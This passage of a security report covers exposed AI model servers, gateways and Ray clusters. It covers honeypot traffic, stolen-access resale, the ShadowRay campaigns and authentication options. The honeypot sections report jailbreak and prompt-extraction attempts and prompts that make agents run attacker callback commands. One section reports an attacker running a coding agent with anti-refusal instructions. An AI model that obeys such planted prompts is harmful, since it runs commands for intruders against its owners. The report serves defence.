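A much starker figure comes from Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and an HTTP authentication gate on only 2% of them. Some of the other 98% may still have required a login, because products such as Open WebUI and n8n have their own login pages, which a test for an HTTP gate can miss.

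### What arrives at a decoy server

In late October 2026 Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection to providers of AI models, put 14 honeypots (decoy servers) online that imitated badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Lenhard also concludes that scanners will find such a server "within minutes", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Over four weeks the honeypots received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

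Most of this traffic (76.5%) only checked whether the server was running, which version it ran and which models it had. Another 7.5% looked for passwords and configuration files, and 6.4% tried to exploit software the decoys didn't run, such as WordPress, or relay traffic through it. Any web server on the internet gets requests like these.

Use of the models made up 5.8% of requests and came from 630 addresses. Attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules or reveal its hidden instructions made up 1.8%, from only 32 addresses. Tampering with the management interface made up 0.7%, or about 3,000 requests, from 342 addresses. Together, these three kinds of abuse aimed at the AI software itself accounted for roughly one request in twelve.

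The more ambitious tampering included about 40 requests that told Ollama to create a model from a system file, such as the one that holds a Linux machine's password hashes. Three senders tried to use the download function to scan Vectoral's internal network, and others tried to replace the model a server was offering. As in the NemoClaw attack, someone who controls the model's responses could alter the tool requests that reach a developer's machine.

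GreyNoise, a company that tracks scanning traffic, found a similar balance. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports 91,403 sessions on GreyNoise's decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, and describes their main purpose as reconnaissance. According to the security blog HackingPassion, a single campaign sent about 80,000 of the requests in 11 days. If sessions and requests are comparable, that campaign produced most of the total, and the 91,000 figure is a poor measure of how many attackers there were.

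Counts like these also include activity by people with no bad intentions. Censys and Shodan, for example, continuously scan the internet to catalogue exposed services. In September 2025, Censys sent its two questions to every open Ollama server, and a decoy using Vectoral's categories would have recorded them as unauthorised use of a model.

Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama and several other products for 90 days. Its report, *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, gives no request totals, so it can't show how common abuse is, but it describes in more detail what successful intruders did. Several installed cryptocurrency miners, programs that earn coins using the victim's processors. Intruders entered the LiteLLM decoy through flaws in how it handled MCP servers, and their miner kept running in memory after its files were gone from the disk. On the Langflow decoy,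 an intruder hid a miner in a folder named after the one that holds settings for Claude Code, a programming assistant.

Other intruders on the LiteLLM decoys wanted credentials. They read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, which takes some knowledge of how LiteLLM works. They also asked which model was behind the gateway. The answer helps an intruder decide whether to steal the key, use the model or leave.

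Wiz also saw attackers send prompts to AI agents whose output the attackers could not see. Each prompt apparently told the agent to run a command that contacted a domain the attacker controlled. If the domain received a lookup, the attacker knew that the agent would run commands and could then send the commands for the actual attack. Wiz did not capture the prompts, but inferred their likely wording from the commands that followed.

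### Theft and resale of model access

Running a large model costs money, so attackers steal access to other people's. The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for this in May 2024, when attackers were using stolen cloud credentials to run commercial models on victims' accounts. Sysdig calculated that, in the worst case, a victim could be charged $46,000 a day for paid services. When a stranger uses a self-hosted Ollama server, the owner pays for the electricity and GPU rent and gets slower responses. If the server is signed in to a paid account, the stranger may also run up charges on that account.

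By 2025 there was an organised black market in which resellers ran reverse proxies that forwarded paying customers' requests to stolen accounts or servers. The blog HackingPassion describes a marketplace that the security company Pillar investigated. It offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December and January. The blog reports this as 972 attacks a day for 40 days, but 35,000 over 40 days is 875 a day. It also gets Ollama's default address wrong, so its details need some caution.

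HackingPassion writes that the marketplace's computing power comes from hijacked servers, but that can only be part of the explanation. An Ollama server can't run Claude or Gemini on its own hardware, because Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights. To sell those models, a reseller needs provider keys or a gateway that holds them. Otherwise, the reseller could only sell a different model, such as a small open one, under a famous name.

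Buyers and resellers therefore have reason to check what they are getting, which may explain some of the odd traffic at Vectoral's decoys. The most common type of test prompt was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with different numbers each time so that a stored answer would be wrong. Other prompts asked the model for its real name and told it not to repeat the one the sender had supplied. One client asked for the product of 17 and 19 6,408 times and told the model to include the word "ROUTER_OK" in its reply, which looks like an automatic check on a supplier. If Vectoral counted these requests as use of the model, they make up about a quarter of that category.

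Some thieves use the models for further attacks. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators who had connected attack tools to its decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers. Two used Strix and HexStrike AI, which automate penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses). The third ran OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests. An open model server suits this work because no provider watches for abuse and the traffic traces back to the server's owner.

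### Foreign traces on real servers

Decoys are limited as evidence because researchers build them to attract attention. Rapid7's scan is more persuasive because it covered servers that people had apparently set up for their own use. On November 10, 2026, Rapid7 read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%).

When a stranger downloads or creates a model on an Ollama server, the model appears in the server's model list. Rapid7 found entries on 3,091 servers with names that suggest an automated test and sometimes contain the server's own IP address. It found models that came from a bare IP address on 1,817 servers, and models from free tunnels or throwaway download sites on 1,721 servers. One server can have several of these traces.

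The downloads are useful to an attacker even if nobody runs the model. When a server fetches a file from the attacker's address, the attacker learns that the server obeys commands and can make outbound connections. Vectoral's decoys received the same kind of request, so the two sources support each other.

Another 1,190 servers listed models called gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus. Cornelißen suspects that these are small models under false names, and a reseller might have renamed them. But owners also rename models, because some programs only work with models that have specific names. Even without these servers, the markers alone affect 40% of the total.

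On 55 servers, the names contained encoded paths to password files, cloud settings and similar files. The paths show which files somebody wanted, but there is no proof that anybody obtained them. The technique resembles an exploit of an old flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 doesn't know which versions these servers ran. LeakIX checked versions in February and estimated that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers in its data were still vulnerable to that flaw.

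Some of the markers dated from June and were still on the list in November. Presumably nobody had checked the list in those five months, or nobody had realised that an outsider had added them. Checking the list takes a minute, but a clean list proves little because an intruder can also delete entries.

If the owner finds a model that nobody on the team installed, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. Cornelißen recommends cutting off access and saving the logs and the model list before deleting anything. The owner then uses a different machine to replace every credential the server could read, and rebuilds the server, because deleting the unfamiliar model isn't enough.

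### Are these mostly hobby machines?

Many of these servers may belong to hobbyists and hold nothing worth protecting. There is decent evidence for this in the case of Ollama. SentinelLABS found that 56% of Ollama hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. In the Censys data, 87% of running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, small enough for an ordinary gaming PC. A machine that appears in only one scan over 293 days is also unlikely to be a company's production server.

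LeakIX concludes that the open servers it found are not hobby setups, because Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo host more of them than any other networks. But those four companies host only about 4,100 of the 12,269 servers, or a third, and hobbyists rent cheap servers from some of them too. SentinelLABS's figures depend heavily on how it classifies hosts. When it sorts the same hosts into broader groups, large cloud providers and telecom or residential networks have 32% each.

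SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the hosts advertise tool calling, and takes this as a sign that they can run code and reach other systems. This probably overstates the danger, because Ollama reports tool calling as a property of the model, whether or not any tools are connected. A stranger who connects directly to Ollama usually gets the model's tool request back as text. Similarly, Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of open servers and suspects that many belong to systems that search internal documents. The documents would be in a vector database, which may or may not be open as well.

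The typical exposed Ollama server probably holds little of value to its owner, but a reseller can still use its GPU. If the server is on a home connection, an attacker can also use it to disguise an attack, because websites tend to trust traffic from residential addresses. SentinelLABS counted about 5,000 hosts that had models running and were available 87% of the time on average, which is reliable enough to build a service on.

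The objection is much weaker for gateways and workflow builders. A hobbyist's LiteLLM server may hold a provider key billed to a credit card, and a hobbyist's n8n server may hold the password to an email account. These are also the products whose growth Censys measured. Attackers also don't seem to separate companies from hobbyists before they start. They send the same simple inventory requests to every address, and a firm's forgotten test server ends up on the same lists as a student's laptop.

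## Why AI platforms get less care than other production systems

Researchers and security companies give half a dozen reasons why organisations leave these services open. The makers of the tools designed them for private networks. Experiments turn into services without anyone reviewing them. Data teams set up servers that the security team doesn't know about, and nobody agrees on who owns them. Managers want quick results from expensive GPUs. Many people take "AI risk" to mean what a model might output or do, and think little about the server it runs on.

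The evidence on design is good because the makers and critics of one product, Ray, have argued about it publicly since 2023. Evidence for the other explanations comes mainly from surveys, most of which measured something slightly different.

### Ray and the trusted network

Ray, the cluster scheduler, began at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyscale develops it and sells a hosted version. The PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts the open-source project, reports more than 237 million downloads.

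Ray runs whatever code it receives, whether that is a training experiment or a rootkit (software that hides an intruder), and by default anyone who could reach the dashboard's port could submit a job. Ray's security page states that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Ray doesn't isolate the jobs in a cluster from each other or limit what each developer can do there, so teams that need separation have to run separate clusters.

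This assumption is old. In an early version of the same page, Ray's developers told operators to keep Ray on a secure network without public ports, but acknowledged that this was "not always feasible". For those cases they offered a password on Redis, a general-purpose database that Ray used internally. So they already knew that some people would run Ray on insecure networks, and thought a password was worth having there.

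Ray's defaults didn't fit the assumption very well either. According to the security company Aikido (2025), versions 1.0.0 to 2.49.2 bound internal services to 0.0.0.0, and version 2.50.0 restricted this binding. In the Ray forum thread *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user had blocked one such port with a firewall rule but worried about the others. The user considered Ray's encryption option "overkill" for simple use and asked for software that was safe by default.

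### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

The security firm Bishop Fox told Anyscale about the missing authentication on August 28, 2023. It became public in November as CVE-2023-48022, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anyscale fixed four other flaws that researchers had reported, but did not fix this one and disputed that it was a flaw.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that a vulnerability normally lets people do something they shouldn't be able to do, whereas anyone who can send requests to Ray's dashboard can already run any code, because that is the product's purpose. A bug that lets the same person run code by another route therefore gives them nothing new. On this view, the security boundary is the network around the cluster, and an operator who puts the dashboard on the internet has removed it. Anyscale also feared that a login would become a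 "facade of security" that users trusted instead of isolating their clusters. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

Many Ray users weren't following the documentation, and some of the instructions didn't help them do so. Oligo Security, which sells protection for running applications, found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines) encouraged people to open the dashboard on 0.0.0.0. The industry experts Oligo spoke to didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs.

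The dispute also made the problem harder to find. The flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), is still labelled "Disputed". The CVE programme takes no side in such disputes, but Oligo reports that many scanners skip disputed entries. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't list the flaw at first. A company could therefore scan its servers and get no warning. NVD also classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Bishop Fox reported that as a separate flaw, so a search of the database for missing authentication may miss CVE-2023-48022.

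### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers were submitting jobs to open Ray dashboards, and named the campaign ShadowRay. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. The oldest malicious job dated from September 5, 2023, more than two months before the flaw became public. Anyscale responded that it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*.

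Most of the intruders installed cryptocurrency miners or opened remote command lines. Oligo also found passwords for production databases, private SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe on the clusters. Many clusters ran with root privileges.

Oligo also estimated that the compromised machines might be worth almost a billion dollars. That figure needs some caution because it describes what the hardware would cost to rent, and the attackers will have earned far less from mining on it. Oligo cites Amazon rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine, and even at that price, it would take about 1,165 machines rented for a full year to reach a billion dollars.

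A different group exploited the same weakness in 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), another Oligo report, describes how the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster. The cryptocurrency miners used about 60% of the processors, probably so that the owner wouldn't notice a slowdown, and ran under the names of ordinary system processes. Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a miner was running on the GPU. The attackers could also read Ray's job logs to find out why an attempt had failed. GitLab removed the account that hosted their software on November 5, and by November 10 the group had moved to GitHub.

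Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. The count comes from Shodan and includes honeypots, so the real number may be much smaller, as with the unfiltered Ollama totals.

Closing the dashboard's port to the internet or requiring a login would have stopped both campaigns at the first step. Anyscale could fairly say that clusters on properly isolated networks were safe from these attackers. But after two years of warnings, some operators still had not isolated their clusters, and people who had never read the documentation were harmed.

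### Ray's token login

Three days after the second Oligo report, Anyscale announced a token login for Ray. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, admitted that relying on the network alone was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". The announcement described the login as "opt-out", meaning on unless the operator turns it off, but version 2.52.0 came out on November 26 with it off by default.

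The security company VulnCheck treated that default itself as a vulnerability and rated it 9.3 out of 10. The CVE programme withdrew the entry six days later. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". Anyscale prevailed because the rules let a vendor define what its product is supposed to protect against.

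Another flaw is stronger evidence against the trusted-network argument because it affected developers who had exposed nothing. CVE-2025-62593 allowed a web page to submit jobs to Ray on a developer's own laptop through DNS rebinding, which also worked against Ollama. The attack could succeed even on a private network because the requests came from the developer's own browser. Ray had tried to block browsers by rejecting requests whose User-Agent header (the field where a program identifies itself) began with "Mozilla", but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that header.

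Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. On August 17, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, now describes isolation and authentication as "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other", which is close to what the critics wanted in 2023.

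According to Ray's token documentation, version 2.59 turns on authentication by default for local clusters. However, if an operator starts a cluster from the command line and no token exists, Ray prints a warning and runs without authentication. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. According to that version's documentation, the main machine won't start without a token unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication.

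The token is still a fairly basic control. Everyone on a cluster shares one, it never expires, and Ray stores it in plain text. It provides authentication but almost no authorization, since anyone who has it can run anything. Anyscale's earlier worry about a facade therefore had some basis. A token will keep out a stranger scanning the internet, but it won't limit a careless colleague or someone who copies the token file from a laptop.

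Ray is an extreme case, but Wiz names other AI tools that ship without authentication, including Marimo, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama, ChromaDB and Milvus. Companies that package such tools can add the missing protection themselves. For example, version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform applies Ray's network advice by default.

### Reviews, inventories and owners

AI software is now common enough that a security team should expect to find some. Wiz reports that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software, 81% use managed AI services and 63% host their own models. Its post doesn't give the number of environments or define "AI software", which might include a programming library inside another application. The figures measure adoption, not how well these systems are protected.

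IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report covers controls more directly. The 2026 edition includes 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. IBM sells data security products. The table combines IBM (2025), IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) and Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

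| Finding | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Had a breach of AI models or applications | 13% | About 20% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Required IT approval before anyone deployed AI | 45% | 38% |
| Had no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI | 63% | 68% |

The often-quoted 92% figure describes about 110 organisations, all of which had already had an AI-related breach. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, "proper" controls include permissions based on a person's role and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), so a company that required a password everywhere but no second factor might be among the 92%.

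Only 40% of all 602 organisations applied access controls to AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly half of the organisations without an AI breach lacked these controls, compared with nearly all of those with one. This large difference fits the idea that access controls prevent breaches. But people who have just had a breach are also more likely to call their controls inadequate, and every organisation IBM studied had had some kind of breach.

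The approval figures only indirectly support the idea that experiments become services without a review. In the 62% of organisations that don't require IT approval, a data scientist can start a server without breaking any rule. Shadow AI, or AI that staff use without permission, is weaker evidence because much of it is people pasting text into a public chatbot. A firm can miss this use and still have a complete list of its servers.

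The ShadowRay clusters better show what happens when nobody reviews an experiment. Ray's security page describes the dashboard and the job service as developer tools, but Oligo found them open on clusters that were answering customers' queries and held live payment tokens. Somebody had connected a development tool to production systems without changing how people reached it. Similarly, an outdated copy of Ray can keep running after everyone has upgraded their own, so Saglam tells users to check base images, automated build machines and long-lived notebook environments.

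Only 19% of organisations in the 2026 study coordinated their AI governance and security teams, according to Security Management. Ray's documentation makes "platform providers" responsible for the network and developers responsible for the code. In a large company those may be two departments, and even if both have read the documentation, each may assume that the other has closed the port. A researcher who rents a machine and installs Ray has both jobs, and may not know that securing the network is one of them. Strangers' models stayed on open Ollama servers for months, which suggests that nobody was looking after many of those servers.

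### Deadlines, GPUs and ideas about AI risk

It is plausible that organisations neglect security because they are in a hurry, but this claim rests mostly on interpretation. IBM blamed "do-it-now AI adoption" in its 2025 report, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. The published findings show that policies and controls were missing, but not whether this was because of a deadline or because nobody had thought of writing a policy.

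High GPU prices give teams an incentive to skip security reviews. At the highest Amazon price that Oligo cites, a machine costs about $98 an hour, so leaving it idle for a two-week review would cost around $33,000. A manager would notice that bill immediately, while an open port may never cause a loss. The same prices also attract cryptocurrency miners. Teams could avoid the idle cost by doing the review before the rental begins, but that requires planning ahead.

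Nobody seems to have surveyed whether people neglect servers because they think AI risk comes from models. IBM found that AI-related incidents frequently had ordinary causes, such as compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud accounts. Organisations that ran open-source AI and those that bought it from vendors had similar incident rates. A security programme that only tested how a model responds to hostile prompts would miss most of these causes.

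People still have reason to worry about attacks on models. The most expensive types of incident in IBM's data were model inversion, in which attackers reconstruct training data from a model's answers ($6.07 million on average), and prompt injection, in which they insert instructions into the text a model reads ($5.89 million).

In IBM's follow-on survey in May 2026, 85% of respondents planned to spend more on security after learning about the hacking abilities of the newest AI models. In the original study, only 64% planned to do so after having a breach. News about powerful models apparently does more to increase security budgets than a breach does, but this is weak evidence about priorities because some of the money may well go to servers.

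### AI or just new software?

All of this assumes that AI services get less care than other software. A fair test would sample servers at the same hosting companies, some running AI products and others running ordinary products first released in the same year, and compare how many have no login and how far behind they are on updates. Nobody appears to have published such a study. IBM reports no matching figure for access controls on other new systems, and Censys, which measured the growth in exposure, chose its products because they were AI tools.

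Indirect evidence suggests that AI is only part of the explanation, because these organisations weren't looking after their older systems especially well either. In the same 2026 study, 53% of organisations didn't encrypt their sensitive data and another 10% weren't sure, according to Security Management. The remaining 37% did, slightly fewer than the 40% with access controls on AI, even though encryption is decades old. Fewer than half were actively securing the accounts that software uses to log in to other software.

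Comparing AI products also suggests that default settings matter more than a careless attitude to AI. Ollama and Open WebUI are of a similar age, and people often install them together, but Hou and colleagues found that Open WebUI, which requires a login by default, was open to strangers far less often. Databases had been left open in much the same way years earlier, and the early warning on Ray's security page was about Redis, which isn't specific to AI.

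Without a comparable figure for other exposed systems, such as wikis or shop websites, it is hard to know whether the four-month lag on n8n servers is unusual. The evidence on upkeep therefore doesn't establish whether AI platforms get less care than other production systems.

The gap in care probably has more to do with new software with unsafe defaults than with AI itself. But AI does add to the problem. The number of exposed servers is growing quickly, so many of the people who run them are new to the job, and the hardware is valuable even when the data is not. Many of these tools also run code on request, so a missing login is more dangerous than it would be on a wiki.

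### Lighter controls for research

A research group might object that the controls used for payment systems would waste its time. Its members need to run unreviewed code because their research consists of writing and changing code. The data may be public, and the cluster may exist for only a week. If all five members are allowed to run anything, giving each one separate permissions protects very little. Anyscale's principle of a firm boundary with freedom inside it suits such a group well, and requiring an approval form for every experiment might push people to rent machines on their own credit cards.

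This is a good argument for fewer controls inside the boundary, but not for leaving the boundary open, since attackers want the GPUs even if the data is public. The boundary also has to be small because, as Saglam points out, every machine and service inside it can in effect submit work to the cluster. On a university network, that could include thousands of student laptops.

The argument weakens further when a second team uses the platform. Google Cloud describes how to give several teams separate Ray clusters on shared infrastructure, but warns that the separation is only enough for "trusted code and teams that trust each other with their data". It suggests separate infrastructure for other cases. Outside code also weakens the argument, because a model or library downloaded from a stranger runs with the researcher's access.

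It stops applying altogether once other people depend on the cluster's output or the cluster holds something that matters elsewhere, such as a customer database password or a company's payment token. This can happen without anyone announcing that the experiment is over. A researcher who pastes a production password into a notebook to test one query has already made the notebook part of production, and the password stays there after the test.

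Lighter controls also save less time than they used to. When a script starts a new local cluster in Ray 2.59, Ray creates and uses an authentication token automatically. Clusters assembled by hand from several machines take more work because someone must copy the same token to each machine.

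## Authentication for model servers and tool servers

A service can identify its callers more securely than with a shared token like Ray's. The methods differ mainly in how easily an operator can withdraw access and how much damage a leaked credential can do. Many AI products offer only the weaker methods, and in some the login protects less of the server than an operator would expect.

### Five ways to identify a caller

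Without a login, the caller sends no credential and the server doesn't check who is calling. No credential can leak, but the operator can't block an unwanted caller by revoking one and has to change the network instead.

A shared key is a long random string that every caller sends with each request, usually in a header called Authorization. The server compares it with its own copy. Anyone who obtains the key gets the same access as every other caller, and the logs can't show whose copy leaked. To revoke the key, the operator has to replace it on the server and in every application that uses it, ideally at the same time, so people tend to put it off. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, a guide to a server based on vLLM, describes such a key as "basic protection" and suggests encrypting connections as well.

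The key also has to be secret. Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the product's default master key or required no login, according to the security company Corgea. Attackers used the same default key on Wiz's decoys.

When each caller has its own key, the server looks up the key to find its owner and the owner's permissions. LiteLLM's virtual keys work this way. The operator can delete one key without affecting other callers, and a leaked key grants only its owner's permissions. Per-caller keys suit programs fairly well but people less well, because a key works without a second factor and may still be valid long after its owner has changed jobs.

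When employees sign in through an identity provider, the provider checks their passwords and the application never sees them. The provider is usually the company's existing directory of staff logins at Microsoft, Google or Okta, and the usual standard is OpenID Connect. When an employee opens the chat page, the page redirects the browser to the provider, where the employee logs in, with a second factor if the company requires one. The provider then sends the browser back with a short-lived code, which the chat page's server exchanges for a signed token that identifies the employee. The server checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, and that the provider issued it for this application.

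When somebody leaves, the company disables one account instead of looking for their keys in a dozen products. A stolen token works until it expires, which takes about an hour for Microsoft's access tokens, according to Open WebUI's *SSO (OAuth, OIDC, Trusted Header)*. But the application also starts its own session after login, which can outlast the token. In Open WebUI, if the server can't renew an expired Microsoft token, the user loses access to SharePoint files and some tools but can keep chatting. An administrator who disables an account in the directory should therefore also end that person's Open WebUI sessions.

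Programs that call each other without a human involved can use mutual TLS. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does too. The client sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign data exchanged at the start of the connection. The server checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate is still valid, and that the client has the matching key.

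The private key never crosses the network, so somebody who reads the traffic or a log file gets nothing reusable. A thief has to copy the key from the machine, and can then impersonate that machine until the certificate expires or other servers start rejecting it. The organisation can publish a list of revoked certificates, but every server has to check it. Many organisations instead issue certificates that last only hours or days, which requires software to renew them. Mutual TLS would suit the connection from the gateway to the model server in the purchasing example, but it would not identify the employee who asked the question.

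### What the products offer

| Product | Login in a plain installation | Built-in methods | Separate permission for management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | None | None for the local server | No |
| vLLM | None until the operator sets a key | Shared key for some endpoints | No |
| Triton | None | Shared secrets for groups of functions (beta); mutual TLS for gRPC | Yes, with a separate secret |
| Open WebUI | Email and password | Passwords, second factor, OpenID Connect, staff directories, keys per user | Yes, with roles and groups |
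| MLflow | None until the operator turns it on | Username and password; OpenID Connect through a plugin | Yes, with roles |

Ollama issues API keys for its cloud service at ollama.com, but creating one does not protect a server on port 11434. The keys never expire, so the owner has to revoke an old key by hand.

Triton is NVIDIA's model server. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* assumes that a gateway or proxy will handle logins and that Triton will receive "only trusted, validated requests". For servers without such protection, it recommends mutual TLS, which is off by default. The setting covers only gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call each other, and NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* lists no equivalent for HTTP. Triton accepts both protocols by default, so an operator who turns on mutual TLS also has to turn off HTTP or protect it another way.

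Open WebUI has the most complete set of options of the five, according to its *Authentication & Access*. It can also let the identity provider create and remove accounts automatically through the SCIM standard. One setting merges accounts with the same email address. With it on, a person could register with a colleague's address and take over the colleague's account if the identity provider doesn't verify addresses.

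MLflow's built-in login is much more basic. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, there is no limit on login attempts, and the only way to log out is to close the browser. Passwords saved in MLflow's credentials file are unencrypted. The login also came with a default administrator password, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists as a critical flaw (severity 9.8 out of 10), fixed in version 3.8.0rc0. It is safest to set a new password before the first start, whatever the version. For anything larger than a small team, the OpenID Connect plugin is probably better, or the reverse proxy that MLflow's *SSO (Single Sign-On)* gives as the alternative.

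### What vLLM's key covers

vLLM's shared key protects endpoints whose paths begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. The same port also serves many others that ignore the key. The table follows vLLM's security page.

| Function | Endpoints | Key required? | When available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, text, embeddings, speech and the list of models | `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/completions`, `/v1/responses`, `/v1/messages`, `/v1/embeddings`, `/v1/audio/…`, `/v1/models` | Yes | Depends on the model |
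| Scoring and ranking, versioned paths | `/v1/score`, `/v1/rerank`, `/v2/embed`, `/v2/rerank` | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Loading and removing adapters | `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, `/v1/unload_lora_adapter` | Yes | Only with two settings on |
| Text generation for larger installations | `/inference/v1/generate` | Unclear | Only with certain settings |
| Inference through other paths | `/invocations`, `/generative_scoring`, `/pooling`, `/classify`, `/score`, `/rerank` | No | Depends on the model |
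| Pausing, aborting and scaling | `/pause`, `/resume`, `/abort_requests`, `/scale_elastic_ep` | No | On servers that generate text |
| Changing the model's weights | `/init_weight_transfer_engine`, `/update_weights` | No | On servers that generate text |
| Health, version, load and tokenizing | `/health`, `/ping`, `/version`, `/load`, `/tokenize`, `/detokenize` | No | Normally |
| Chat template and tokenizer settings | `/tokenizer_info` | No | Only with a setting on |
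| Development tools | `/server_info`, `/sleep`, `/collective_rpc` and others | No | Only in development mode |
| Performance profiling | `/start_profile`, `/stop_profile` | No | Only with profiling on |
| gRPC inference and control | A separate port | No | Only if the operator opens the port |

Someone without the key can therefore still use the model, most easily through `/invocations`, which leads to the same functions as the protected paths. They can also pause the server for everyone else. The most worrying endpoint is the one that changes the weights, because an attacker could use it to control the model's answers. It exists for reinforcement learning, in which a training program keeps sending the server new weights, and an ordinary company server does not need it.

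The page lists `/inference/v1/generate` both as protected and as a way to bypass the key. The bypass entry is probably left over from an earlier release, since the key covered only `/v1` in vLLM's documentation for version 0.20.0. The page also lists `/cohere/v2/chat/render` as protected, although that path begins with none of the three prefixes. An operator who uses either endpoint can check whether it is protected by sending it a request without a key.

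vLLM plugins can add endpoints. Those outside the protected prefixes need no key unless the plugin has its own login, and vLLM doesn't stop a plugin from replacing a standard endpoint. vLLM's developers tell operators not to rely on the key alone, and to use a reverse proxy that forwards only requests to the endpoints people need.

### How MCP authorization works

An MCP server needs more elaborate authentication because it acts for many users on other systems. If the filing tool in the purchasing example accepted one shared key, the key would not identify the user whose contracts the tool should be able to open. The Model Context Protocol's authorization scheme is based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without giving it a password. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), sets out these steps.

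1. The client, here the chat interface, sends a request without a token. The MCP server returns a 401 error with the address of a short document about itself. It should also list the scopes, or permissions, that the request needs.
2. The client reads the document to find the authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens. It fetches that server's own description and records its identity.
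3. The client needs an ID that the authorization server recognises. The operator can register one in advance, or the client can use a web address as its ID, where the authorization server finds a description of the client.
4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. It names the MCP server it wants to use, and includes a challenge that it derived from a secret. The user logs in and approves the request.
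5. The authorization server returns the browser to the client with a code. If the response also identifies the server that issued it, the client compares this with its record and stops if they differ. The comparison prevents a malicious authorization server from collecting a code that an honest one issued.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It reveals its secret, which proves that it started the login, and names the MCP server again.
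7. The client sends the token in the Authorization header of every request. It must not put the token in the web address, where logs could record it.
8. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular MCP server. An invalid or expired token must get a 401 error. A valid token without the right scope gets a 403, and the client can then ask the user for more.

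Checking which server a token was issued for matters because an agent may use a dozen tool servers of varying quality. Without this check, anyone who controlled a badly made calendar tool could use the tokens it received to open documents in other services. For the same reason, an MCP server must not accept or pass on tokens meant for another service.

Scopes limit the damage from a stolen token, but this protection weakens as a session goes on. When a client requests a new permission, it also requests its existing ones again so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that began the day with permission to read files may end it with one token that can also write files and send email.

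Older instructions are most likely to be wrong about the third step. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) still let clients register themselves automatically as an ordinary option, but the July revision deprecates this. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, points out that most published guides don't yet reflect the change.

Authorization is optional for MCP servers, and these requirements apply only to servers that support it. Some guides wrongly describe OAuth as mandatory for every remote server. There is little survey evidence on how many servers go without authorization. One circulating figure is that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth, but it doesn't show how many are open to strangers. Many MCP servers run as local programs on the user's own machine, and under the specification these should take their credentials from the machine's settings instead. Others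 may use an ordinary key. A more useful survey would count how many remote MCP servers offer their tools to a client that connects without a token.

### A failed check that let callers in

LiteLLM can be a gateway to MCP servers as well as to models. Some MCP servers have their own OAuth login, so LiteLLM has a passthrough feature for callers who present a token for the server behind the gateway. This token isn't a LiteLLM key, so it fails LiteLLM's key check even when the caller is legitimate. The developers added a fallback, presumably to deal with this. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), the fallback meant that the code could continue with an empty identity record when the check failed.

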